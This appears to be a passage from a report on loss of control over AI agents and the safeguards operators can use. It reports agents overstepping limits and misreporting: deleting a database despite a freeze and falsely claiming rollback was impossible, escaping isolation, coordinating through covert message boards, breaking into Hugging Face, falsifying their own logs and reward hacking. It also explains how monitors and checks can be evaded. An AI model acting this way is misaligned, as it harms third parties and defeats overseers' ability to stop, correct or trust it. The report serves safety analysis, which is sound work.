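| Waymo, to November 2026 | A single task on approved roads | Mostly | Police were at the scene of one failure | Permission to use freeways |

Most of these cases became public because something went wrong, so they are better evidence of how safeguards fail than of how often they do.

### The data that an agent said were gone

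In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was using an AI agent from Replit to build an app around a database of business contacts. Replit's platform writes and runs software from plain instructions. According to a press account reprinted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, after nine days he told the agent to "freeze" the code, meaning it should change nothing. When he returned to the project, the agent had erased the database.

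Replit has a rollback function that returns a project to an earlier state. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin wrote in posts reproduced by LatestLY that the rollback worked. Fortune (2025) reports that he suspected the agent had either invented its answer or had no information about the recovery options.

The false statement came after the deletion, while the data were still recoverable, and could have made the loss permanent by persuading Lemkin not to attempt a recovery. The first condition for a false statement to cause a loss of control was met, because whether to attempt a recovery is a decision about control. But the second was not, because Lemkin could check the claim without relying on the agent. The Stack quotes Replit's documentation, which stated that a rollback covers database changes.

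The agent's other explanations were no more useful. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent rated the incident 95 out of 100 as a data catastrophe and wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking". The score hardly fits damage that a standard function could repair. The remark about panic is weak evidence of what went wrong, as are other accounts agents give of their own motives.

The freeze depended on the agent's obedience, because it was only an instruction and the agent still had the access it needed to delete live data. The rollback didn't require the agent to obey or to tell the truth.

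Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible". Two days after Lemkin's post, Masad said the company had begun to separate development databases from live ones automatically. Fortune reported that Replit also improved its rollback system and added a planning-only mode for the agent. Once the databases are separate, an agent that ignores a freeze damages a working copy instead of the data customers use.

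### Why posts on X cannot give a rate

The Loss of Control Observatory collects similar cases from posts on the social network X. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs it with funding from AISI. The Observatory counted 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. In July 2026 alone it counted more than 300, almost twice as many as in June, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026).

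The Observatory counts a case if there is clear evidence suggesting scheming or related behaviour. It might therefore miss some cases of loss of control as the UN panel defines it, such as an innocent hallucination that destroyed a company's records, and include some that fall outside that definition, such as a trivial deception that the user corrected at once.

In some of the cases, agents posed as their human operators or imitated a user's writing style to give themselves permission. Approval rules are a poor safeguard when approval is sent as text that the agent can write itself. Confirmation from a separate device that the agent can't use would avoid this problem.

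Most of the incidents did no significant harm. In one, a personal agent called OpenClaw apparently removed a stranger from the waiting list for a popular gym class in Australia so that its user could have the place. The agent later apologised but could not restore the stranger's position, although the gym's staff presumably could have.

The Observatory can't calculate a failure rate because it can't count all the failures or all the opportunities to fail. It records a failure only if a user notices it, thinks it matters and posts about it. Most people who posted in 2026 were software developers, so failures in other jobs are probably less visible. Nobody knows how many times people used agents without incident either.

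The rise in July could therefore have several causes. In this example, all the figures are invented:

| Month and explanation | Agent sessions | Sessions with an incident | Share that users post | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 10 million | 1,000 | 15% | 150 |
| July, if agents misbehave twice as often | 10 million | 2,000 | 15% | 300 |
| July, if people use agents twice as much | 20 million | 2,000 | 15% | 300 |
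| July, if people post twice as readily | 10 million | 1,000 | 30% | 300 |

The last explanation is plausible for at least part of the increase, because the break-in at Hugging Face became news in the second half of July and may have prompted people to look for similar behaviour and report it. The Observatory says it probably underestimates the problem, and it is probably right, since many failures go unnoticed. But an undercount can still show a false trend if people start reporting a larger or smaller share of cases.

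The Observatory also rates a growing proportion of incidents as more severe. It rates severity by the degree of deception or misalignment, so this trend doesn't mean that the damage is growing.

Other sources count incidents by different rules, so differences between the totals reflect those rules more than the behaviour of AI agents. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports 148 new entries in the AI Incident Database for May, June and July, although that database covers many kinds of AI harm. An automated monitor at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counted the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's entire study of nearly 700 cases as one incident. *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (OECD, 2026) shows that the monitor classified most news articles about the study as describing actual harm, but one as describing only a possible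 future harm.

A company that keeps complete logs can calculate how often its models gain unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. After the Hugging Face break-in became public, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. The Institute for Security and Technology reports that Anthropic found six runs, in three incidents, in which Claude had gained such access. That is about one run in 23,500. Anthropic's later assessment covers a fourth incident.

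That figure applies only to security evaluations like these, in which the model was told to hack something. The review also shows that a failure can go unnoticed in a company's own records for months. The earliest incident dated from April, and Anthropic found it only when it went looking in July.

### Eight weeks from first sign to shutdown

The most fully documented case is the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so it had turned off the filters that stop the public versions from hacking. The main remaining safeguard was isolation. Most of the agents were supposed to have no access to the internet or to one another.

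They got around both restrictions, and by mid-May agents in training runs were leaving messages for each other on a shared internal service. The following dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and from the company's technical report:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or its significance |
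| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to a hacking evaluation | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop |
| 4–7 July | The agents' activity crashed the shared service | Staff took it offline, blocked known weaknesses and restarted the evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents regained internet access and built a new message board | OpenAI did not notice |
| 10–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion |
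| 19–20 July | Agents took control of an OpenAI research cluster, which triggered an alert | OpenAI stopped the evaluation and discovered the link to Hugging Face |
| 23–29 July | No further break-ins reported | OpenAI shut down the family of models, finding one remaining version on 29 July |

The isolation failed, but OpenAI's monitoring produced useful alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July. After the first, staff correctly identified the message board and the evaluation behind it, but let the evaluation continue. After the second, they treated the symptoms by rebuilding the shared service. This happened to erase the message board, but the leaders of the response did not yet understand what it was for. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and the company accepts that some could have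 led to an earlier response.

OpenAI learned of its own part in the break-in almost by accident. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day, according to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether its data were affected. The link emerged only on 20 July, after agents attacked OpenAI's infrastructure and set off an alarm. Investigators then found passwords and keys in the agents' files that matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced.

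METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest independent account of the break-in. Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched in the evaluation, about 1,200 found the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it, and about 700 took part in the attack. The attack died down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face's containment and the end of those runs therefore did more to stop the attack than any decision at OpenAI.

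Hugging Face's own reconstruction of the intrusion lists roughly 17,600 actions over four and a half days, an average of nearly three a minute. A person can't review each action at that pace, and the company relied substantially on AI-based defences to detect it. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that this reliance on AI-based defences made Hugging Face an unusual target. An organisation with weaker defences might have found out later and suffered more damage.

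The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They also obtained passwords, limited internal data and four private code repositories, and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. Engineers can rebuild servers and replace passwords, but they can't be sure of retrieving every copy of data that has been public. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

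METR's findings also weaken the safeguard of checking an agent's claims against records of its activity, which seem independent of the agent's word. Agents researched ways to falsify their own records because they wrongly expected the evaluation's scorer to inspect them. They succeeded in falsifying parts of about 7 per cent of the records that METR examined, although every falsification METR saw was small. The check is reliable only if the agent cannot alter the records.

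METR's investigation had limits. Three people worked at OpenAI for six days, with so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted.

OpenAI argues that safeguards it already had would have changed the outcome. It had been monitoring the written reasoning of many of its models, but not in these evaluations. It says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging but not a fair test, because the company had improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident. Staff would also have had to act on the alert, and on 27 June they had decided not to stop.

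OpenAI has since changed its rule for the most severe alerts. Staff should now pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That is a great improvement on three weeks, but agents acting at the average pace of the Hugging Face break-in would still take about 80 actions in that time.

### A careless firm or a warning?

The law professor Kate Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that the models escaped because a company disabled its safeguards and built its containment badly. She quotes Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits, who called the incident "a containment failure with the safeties turned off".

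Klonick also thinks OpenAI benefited from presenting the incident as the work of models capable enough to break out, which can seem impressive, instead of admitting to a badly built test, which would look negligent. She worries that legislators who accept this account will focus on emergency shutdowns for overly powerful machines and neglect ordinary duties such as audits and incident reports.

Her explanation accounts well for how the break-in was possible and why it lasted so long. The Institute for Security and Technology compared the break-in with the incidents at Anthropic and AISI that summer and found that, in all of them, some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet. The choice of tasks contributed too. The evaluation had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up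 93 per cent of the problems that agents discussed on the message board during the incident.

The UN panel is more concerned that the agents pursued goals of their own and concealed what they were doing. It argues that stopping them this time doesn't guarantee that people can reliably control AI agents, particularly more capable ones. This reading explains why the agents tried to get out at all, which careless management can't explain.

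Two comparisons help to separate the model's contribution from the company's. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI disclosed in July that earlier models had met the same obstacle and given up. This supports the panel's view, since the weakness was the same but the models were different. OpenAI also ran the same type of evaluation with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT users get. The models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases, which supports Klonick's view.

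A hundredfold reduction might still not be enough when a developer runs tens of thousands of agents. If we crudely assume that it applied equally to the 700 attackers, seven would remain. Seven agents would be much less likely to build on each other's discoveries, but a single agent started the main message board.

Klonick's comparison to an open door fits less well with the full accounts that OpenAI and METR published a month later. The agents faced a barrier, but it was weak and other safeguards were missing. They got through partly by finding flaws in the shared software that its makers didn't know about. OpenAI had made that easier by giving many isolated agents access to the same service, which was itself connected to the internet.

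The security expert Bruce Schneier writes in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that OpenAI turned a major security failure into a public relations opportunity, but that the implications are real and much more general.

A more careful company would probably have prevented this break-in, or at least stopped it in June. The panel's question about more capable agents remains open because careful design can also fail. OpenAI's next models got through even AISI's hardest test network, but that network had no active defenders, and Hugging Face's defenders detected a real attack.

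### A model held back before release

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September after internal tests. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of its alignment standards (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

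The safeguard here was a standard that a model had to meet before public release. Employees found the problem before then, so the company did not have to withdraw a model that customers were already using. The company also gave up a planned product while its rivals were releasing theirs, which is evidence that competition does not always override caution.

One rejected model shows that the tests can detect a problem, but not how many problems they miss. A model that hid the same tendencies would have passed, and nobody would have known the tests had failed. Developers can also weaken a test by using it repeatedly. Suppose a developer revises a flawed model after each failure without fixing the flaw, and each version has an independent 20 per cent chance of passing. The chance that at least one of five versions passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent.

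OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The release is reassuring only if the company corrected the tendencies that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, rather than just making them harder to detect. Either could produce a better score on the same tests.

A test before release also comes too late to make internal use safe. The model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in was a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a release standard would never have applied to it. OpenAI said afterward that it would set stricter alignment requirements throughout a model's development, which could cover this gap if it applies them before giving a model access to its systems.

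### What a restricted domain buys

Waymo's driverless cars have the strongest safety record of any autonomous AI system in large-scale public use. Fortune (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026. Its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers.

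This is Waymo's own analysis, and the result depends on which human drivers it treats as comparable. The record also provides little evidence about the rarest accidents. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles driven, so average drivers covering the same distance would be involved in about three deaths, which is too few for a reliable comparison. But the difference in ordinary injuries is large, and no general-purpose agent has a comparable record.

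Despite the record, control failed in November 2026, when several Waymo cars entered a stretch of freeway closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. California still barred its driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and the company then paused its freeway service nationwide for the second time that year.

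The officers were trying to direct traffic, and one vehicle briefly did not respond as they intended. Crash statistics would not have revealed this problem. A system can be very safe on average and still fail to obey an unusual command from someone with authority over it. Several cars made the same mistake at the closure, as one might expect of a fleet running similar software. By the end of November, Waymo had issued two safety recalls, one of which did not yet have a fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

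The restriction to one task made both the record and the response possible. Driving can be measured in miles and compared with human driving, so Waymo can calculate the kind of rate that the Loss of Control Observatory cannot. The restriction also made it possible to withdraw permission in parts, so California could remove freeways, where cars had failed, without ending the service in cities. A week later, Waymo's cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

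An operator can get some of these benefits with other agents by giving them a narrow job. If a company lets an agent issue refunds of up to £50 and do nothing else, it can count the wrong refunds, compare them with its employees' mistakes and lower the limit when something goes wrong. Replit's separation of live and development databases is a similar restriction.

This is harder with a general-purpose agent, such as one that can browse the web and write and run programs. Its use has no equivalent of the mile, because an hour of correcting spelling carries much less risk than an hour of changing a payment system. The agent can also combine actions it is allowed to take in ways that nobody considered when giving it permission. A good record on past tasks may therefore do little to predict how it will handle new ones.

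The boundary is also less secure for an agent than for a self-driving car. An agent that becomes better at programming also becomes better at finding flaws in the software that confines it, whereas driving better doesn't help a car extend the area where it is allowed to drive. OpenAI's isolated test environment was also a restricted domain, and agents left it by using the skill that the company was testing.

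## What an operator needs to keep control

A narrow job makes an agent easier to control, but the operator still needs a way to tell, before anything goes wrong, whether they have control. An online shop might use an AI agent to handle complaints. The agent reads customers' messages, looks up their orders, issues refunds and edits customer records. It works day and night and normally issues 40 refunds an hour, worth £20 on average. (All figures for the shop are invented.) Even in this small job, two ordinary permissions can be dangerous together. If the agent can change the bank details on a record and then send a refund to the new account, a fraudster only has to persuade it to do both to steal the money.

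### Conditions that an operator can check

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The definition excludes goals that would come about without any action, such as the sun rising.

They derive four requirements, mostly from cybernetics, the study of feedback and regulation. A heating system illustrates them. Someone must be able to set the temperature and change it later. A control loop must repeatedly sense the temperature, decide what to do and act. The system also needs a range of responses that matches the disturbances it will meet, which the cyberneticist Ross Ashby called requisite variety. For example, it needs enough power for a blizzard and must take readings often enough to keep up with changes in the weather. Finally, the goals of the system's parts must agree with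 the goal of the whole.

A refund agent can easily fail the last requirement. Future Humanism's *Silent failure at scale* retells a case attributed to IBM, in which a customer persuaded a service agent to approve a refund outside company policy and then left a good review. The agent began granting more such refunds, apparently because its training had rewarded good reviews. If the second-hand account is accurate, this was ordinary reward hacking.

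Requisite variety depends on what people will do, as well as on the equipment they own. Suppose a shop has a stop switch for its agent, but only one manager may use it. If she doesn't work at weekends, nobody can use the switch on a Saturday.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), writing mainly about autonomous weapons in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that having a person "in the loop" is not enough for control. That person may only press a button when a light comes on, without the information or options to do anything else. The paper sets two necessary conditions for control, called tracking and tracing.

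Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant facts and human reasons. One of their examples is an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The refund agent might similarly approve genuine claims because honest customers tend to attach photographs. The shop can test this by changing only the fact that should matter, sending the same message and photograph about a parcel that was never returned. If the agent still issues the refund, it is not tracking returns.

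Tracing means that at least one person who designs or runs the system can understand what it is capable of, what effects it may have, and that others may hold them responsible for those effects. Nobody fully understands what a language model can do, but an operator can understand what an agent could do to the shop through a particular account if that account is limited enough.

Together, these ideas give the shop four things to check:

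| Condition | How the shop can check it |
|---|---|
| A stated goal | Two managers apply the refund policy to the same 20 claims and reach the same decisions |
| A working loop | Someone plants a bad refund and times how long staff take to notice and correct it |
| Enough responses | Staff can block refunds and record edits separately, including on a Sunday night |
| A person able to act | A named person on each shift may stop the agent without asking, knows how, and has no other job that prevents it |

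The loop also has to be fast enough. The loss from a fault is roughly the agent's pace, multiplied by the harm per action and the time staff take to stop it. If a fault makes the agent issue a £50 refund every ten seconds, the shop loses £36,000 if staff take two hours to stop it and £600 if they take two minutes. An operator who can't make people react faster can still slow the agent down or make each action less harmful.

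Chin and colleagues' definition concerns the shop's goals, so the shop could lose control even if its agent did nothing wrong, for example if other people's AI systems flooded it with false claims. The definition covers more than losing control of an AI system, but it is useful because it shows that a well-behaved agent isn't enough to keep control.

### Deciding the limits beforehand

An operator who approved every refund would lose the benefit of automation, but one who reviewed only the monthly totals would find some problems too late. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that people therefore need to exercise much of their oversight before an agent acts. The paper builds on the work of the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who divided the supervision of automated systems into planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. Monitoring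 gets harder as a machine does more, so supervisors have to do more of their work before and after it runs.

Baum and colleagues want the operator to write down four kinds of guidance, which for the shop might look like this:

- **Purposes:** settle valid claims within two days, but put accuracy before speed.
- **Boundaries:** refund only the card that paid, and never delete a record.
- **Considerations for unclear cases:** customers should not lose out because they write English badly.
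- **Triggers for handing over to a person:** a claim above £50, or a third claim from the same customer in a month.

The considerations matter because individually reasonable decisions can add up to a bad pattern. In Baum and colleagues' example, an agent manages a research leader's calendar and declines some meetings, each for a good reason. Over a week, most of the refusals fall on students she is supposed to supervise. The shop's agent might reject claims with confusing descriptions and so turn away many customers who write in a second language. Staff would miss this if they read only single cases, so they also need to compare refusal rates between groups, then revise the guidance.

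The person who sets these limits should also expect to answer for the results. Baum and colleagues hold that this person is responsible even if they weren't at fault, because they had an earlier chance to take precautions.

As Jason Lemkin's code freeze showed, written guidance has no force unless some mechanism makes the agent follow it.

### How each safeguard works on the refund agent

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's. They also recommend applying the principle of least privilege by restricting the agent's authority like that of "an untrusted service account". Stix and colleagues advise asking whether the agent needs a tool at all, then limiting what it may do with the tool.

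In the shop, the refund tool could accept only an order number and an amount, and the payment system could always return the money to the card used for the purchase. A fraudster would then gain nothing by changing the bank details on a record, however persuasive they were.

An operator can limit lasting damage by making the agent's actions reversible where possible. The database can keep the old version of every record the agent edits, and the payment system can hold each refund for 24 hours before sending the money. But someone has to notice the mistake in time, and some effects can't be reversed, such as showing one customer's address to another.

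With a limit of £50 per refund, the agent could still pay a £400 claim in eight parts, so the shop also needs limits per order, per card and per day. The payment system should track these totals, because an agent that can edit customer records might make one customer look like several.

A circuit breaker can halt the agent until a person restarts it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) compares such measures with automatic halts on stock markets and emergency shutdowns of nuclear reactors. If the shop's breaker tripped above 60 refunds an hour, the fault that issues a £50 refund every ten seconds would run for about ten minutes and cost about £3,000.

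Setting the threshold means balancing false alarms against missed losses. If refunds occur independently at an average of 40 an hour, a threshold of 60 causes about ten false alarms a year. A threshold of 50 causes slightly more than one a day, and staff would soon start resetting the breaker without checking why it tripped. Even a good threshold misses slow losses. Two fraudulent £50 refunds an hour would be hard to distinguish from normal variation but would cost £2,400 a day.

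To find those losses, the shop needs records the agent can't write to, because the agent might otherwise alter them, as the OpenAI agents did. The payment system and the database should log each action themselves and store the logs where the agent's account has no access. If the logs include the agent's stated reason for a refund, such as "Customer returned the kettle", that reason may still be false even if nobody has tampered with the entry.

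A check against outside facts addresses this. Before releasing the money, the payment system can look for a warehouse scan of the returned parcel. The scan has to come directly from the warehouse, because if the system relies on a "returned" box that the agent can tick in the customer record, it is still relying on the agent's claim. A scan also shows only that a parcel arrived, not that it contained the kettle, so expensive items may need someone to open the box.

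Some cases should go to a person. Six agencies from five countries published joint guidance on AI agents in May 2026, according to the US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reports that the guidance recommends human approval where errors would be serious, such as before an agent deletes critical records. The triggers for review should depend on facts that other systems can measure, such as the amount, rather than on the agent's own confidence. The reviewer also needs to see the order and the warehouse scan, not just the agent's summary.

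Finally, staff need a tested way to stop the agent. Telling it to stop is only another instruction, which it may not follow. A dependable stop cancels the agent's credentials in the payment system and the database, and blocks refunds already waiting. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a pilot should check before a flight that the aircraft's systems will let them do what they ought to. A shift manager has a similar reason to test the stop regularly and measure how long payments continue after the order to stop.

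The safeguards differ in how well they cope with the two traits that make agents hard to predict:

| Safeguard | If the agent has an unknown ability | If the agent reports falsely |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Works unless the agent can break or bypass the access controls | Works |
| Reversible actions | Work if the agent can't delete the old versions | Work if someone finds the error in time |
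| Spending limits | Work for money, but don't protect records | Work if the payment system does the counting |
| Circuit breakers | Catch sudden changes, but miss slow ones | Work if they use independent counts |
| Protected records | Work unless the agent can reach the storage | Reveal false claims about actions, but not every false reason |
| Checks against outside facts | Fail if the agent can alter the source | Work if the source is independent |
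| Escalation to a person | Fails if the agent finds a harmful action that no trigger covers | Fails if the trigger or the evidence comes from the agent |
| Tested stop | Works unless the agent has other credentials or copies | Works once used, but a false report may delay the decision |
| Instructions or the agent's own assurance | Fail if the agent can disobey without anyone noticing | Fail |

Several of these measures are software barriers, which a model with strong hacking skills might break. The shop can reduce that risk by withholding tools the agent doesn't need, such as one for writing and running programs.

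### When three checks are no better than one

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cybersecurity agency, recommends overlapping layers of security for AI agents. Each layer helps more if it fails for different reasons than the others.

Suppose the shop has three checks on false claims, each of which misses 10 per cent. If they are independent, all three miss 0.1³, or 0.1 per cent. Now suppose that a shared fault disables all three 5 per cent of the time. The share of false claims that gets through becomes:

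0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.05095, or about 5.1 per cent

Out of 1,000 false claims, the shop would pay about 51 instead of one. Adding a fourth check with the same weakness would reduce this only to about 50, while halving the shared fault would reduce it to about 26. The shop should therefore look for faults its checks share before it buys another check.

Separate checks can share weaknesses that are easy to overlook. Three checks might all read the same customer record, run on the same server, depend on one administrator's password or use the same AI model. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their separate error rates would underestimate the chance that they all fail. A warehouse scan, a payment limit and a person looking at the parcel are less likely to fail at the same time.

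The shop can look for shared faults by submitting 200 false claims, spread over several months because a fault may come and go. In this example, each of the three checks would miss about 29 claims, counting both its own errors and the shared fault. About ten claims would get past all three checks, compared with an expected number below one if the misses were independent. Staff could then find out what those ten had in common.

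### Finding accidents in which nothing breaks

Engineers often look for hazards by listing the parts of a system and asking how each could fail. This can miss dangers that come from how working parts interact. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a maintenance assistant retrieves an out-of-date procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it, yet no single part appears to have failed.

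Barrett and colleagues instead use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a four-step method that grew out of work by the engineer Nancy Leveson. The joint guidance from the cybersecurity agencies also recommends "system-theoretic approaches", according to Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*.

The analysts first identify the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, which are system states that could lead to those losses. The shop might lose money, expose private data or cheat honest customers. One hazard is that the shop sends goods to an address its customer did not choose.

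They then draw the control structure. The manager sets limits for the agent, the agent sends commands to the payment system and the database, and information comes back up through logs and customer complaints. The drawing may already show a gap. For instance, if customers can complain only to the agent, the manager won't hear about the agent's mistakes.

In the third step, the analysts go through every command and ask how it could be unsafe. They include commands from people as well as from the machine:

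| How a command can be unsafe | The agent's command to issue a refund | The manager's command to pause the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | An honest customer gets nothing | The manager believes the agent's false explanation |
| Someone gives it when it does harm | The shop pays a false claim | The agent stops on the busiest day, with no staff to take over |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The money leaves before the parcel arrives | The waiting refunds have already gone out |
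| It ends too soon or lasts too long | Monthly refunds continue after the shop has settled the claim | Staff restart the agent before they know the cause |

Finally, they work out what could cause each unsafe command, and how a correct command could still lead to unsafe results. The manager might pause the agent late because her screen updates only once an hour, or the pause command might reach the agent but not the payment queue.

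The same reasoning also helps identify accidents in which every part works as designed. Suppose an impostor writes to the shop, gives a customer's name and order number, and asks to change the address. The agent updates the record, as its instructions allow, and the dispatch system sends a £900 laptop there. A more accurate agent might not have prevented this, but the shop could delay deliveries to new addresses and notify the customer at their old email address.

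STPA starts from the outcomes that people want to avoid, so it doesn't require a list of everything the model can do. But it depends on the control structure that analysts draw, and an unknown ability may create a path that the drawing doesn't include. Barrett and colleagues applied the method to a simple structure with one controller, so they did not cover groups of agents or systems that change their own training. They also left out alignment. The method identifies ways that control can fail, but it doesn't estimate how often they will occur.

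### Why agents can't meet aviation's targets

Other industries do set numerical targets. For large passenger aircraft, catastrophic failures must be "extremely improbable", which engineers take to mean no more than about one in a billion flight hours. The aircraft must also be designed so that no single failure can cause a catastrophe.

The industrial standard IEC 61508 sets four reliability levels for safety functions, such as a valve that shuts off gas. For a function that a plant rarely needs, the lowest level allows one failure in every 10 to 100 times it is needed. The highest level allows one in every 10,000 to 100,000.

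Testing alone can't show that a system meets the strictest reliability targets. To be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would need to run it for about three billion hours, or some 340,000 years, without a failure. They rely instead on the known failure rates of parts, on backup systems that fail independently, and on disciplined software development in which they can trace each requirement to the code that implements it. Nobody can trace a refund policy to particular parameters in a language model. The model's errors also don't resemble wear in a valve, whose failure rate engineers can learn from thousands of similar valves.

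Pan and colleagues argue that any claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence. The shop can meet modest targets this way. If it checks about 3,000 representative refunds, or about three days' worth, and finds no errors, it can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below one in 1,000. For a rate below one in 100,000, it would need about 300,000 refunds without an error, or more than ten months' worth.

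By then, the supplier may have replaced the model. Pan and colleagues stress that evidence applies only to the configuration tested, so after a change to the model, the prompt or a tool, the operator has to retest whatever the change affects. Conditions also change when fraudsters discover which stories work. Current agents can't earn the kind of certificate that aviation demands, because of these problems and the gap between their accuracy and their reliability.

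The operator may be able to certify a barrier instead. Many industrial plants let a complicated control system run the process and rely on a separate, much simpler system to shut it down. The shop's payment limit is a similar barrier, a small piece of ordinary software that engineers can specify and test thoroughly. They can therefore strongly guarantee a maximum daily loss even if they can't say how often the agent will be wrong.

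This works only for harmful actions that a simple rule can identify. Spending limits and access rules can't detect that an agent has unfairly refused a customer or made a wrong medical diagnosis.

### What to do after a failure

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in advice reprinted by New Business, advises organisations to cover agent failures, misuse and loss of control in their incident plans. Gruetzemacher's sequence for responding is to detect the incident, verify it, contain it, neutralise the threat and recover. He wrote it for catastrophes that might require shutting down data centres or power grids, but the order also makes sense for a shop.

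If the circuit breaker trips, staff verify the alarm by comparing recent refunds with warehouse scans. They contain the problem by cancelling the agent's credentials and holding all waiting refunds and deliveries to new addresses. They copy the logs before restarting anything, to avoid erasing evidence as OpenAI did when it rebuilt the agents' shared service.

Next they have to remove the cause. Gruetzemacher warns that relaxing containment before neutralising the threat restores the earlier conditions. In the shop, the cause might be a sentence that a fraudster got the agent to save in a customer's notes, such as a false rule that certain claims need no return. A fresh copy of the agent would read the same note and make the same mistake. If the agent was working against its operators, they would also have to look for other accounts or copies it had created.

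Recovery takes time because restoring the whole database to the previous day would also erase genuine orders. Staff need to reverse only the agent's edits, which they can do if the agent has its own account and the logs identify every change. They should also tell customers whose data may have leaked, because nobody can undo a leak. Before the agent returns, the shop should repeat the tests that would have caught the fault and set lower limits for the agent to start with.

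While the agent is switched off, customers still expect refunds. At five minutes each, a day's 960 refunds would take 80 hours, a day's work for ten people. If the shop has only two people who know how to issue refunds, it can handle only the urgent cases. Having more staff regularly practice issuing refunds would make it easier to leave a faulty agent switched off.

### The price in speed and usefulness

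Safeguards use up some of the time that automation saves. Suppose staff would need 80 hours to handle a day's refunds without the agent, and a person needs ten minutes for each refund that the agent hands over. If the agent hands over 3 per cent of the refunds, staff need about five hours; if it hands over 30 per cent, they need 48. Strict escalation at 30 per cent would still save time, but less than half as much as escalation at 3 per cent.

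Holding every refund for 24 hours makes honest customers wait so that the shop can catch a few bad payments. The shop could instead release refunds below £20 at once, check a random sample of them afterwards, and hold only the larger ones. Service would be faster, though the shop would lose a little more to fraud. The shop should not let an agent delete records alone, because that would save very little time.

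The joint guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) advises organisations to plan for unexpected behaviour, "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". It describes agents as suited to repetitive, well-defined and low-risk tasks. Limiting them to such tasks is sensible while nobody can certify the agents themselves, although it rules out some of the uses that companies find most attractive.

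Some tasks can't be delayed. An agent defending a network against an attack, for example, can't hold each action for a day or wait ten minutes for approval. Its operator has to rely on safeguards that work at the agent's speed, such as narrow permissions, fixed limits and automatic circuit breakers. If these can't keep the worst outcome tolerable, a person should make the decisions, even if that slows the defence.

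## What laws and companies require of developers

A shop can restrict the agent it uses, but it can't control what the developer did with the underlying model before selling it. In the months before release, the developer's own staff run the model, and few people outside the company know what it can do. Laws and company policies determine whether anyone else checks on the developer.

### Rules that start on release day

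Many rules for advanced AI apply only once a company releases a model. In *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026), Helen Toner calls this an "enormous blind spot". Toner, who directs CSET and used to sit on OpenAI's board, writes that the White House recently began, in effect, to require safety tests before a wide release. But by then, a company's staff have already used the model extensively, partly to build its successor. During this internal use, an agent can act directly on other people's computers and harm people who have never been the company's customers.

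Toner suggests repeating the usual pre-release tests on a company's best internal models, perhaps every quarter. Later, governments could borrow methods from other industries where the work itself is risky. Financial regulators, for example, keep "resident examiners" in the offices of major banks.

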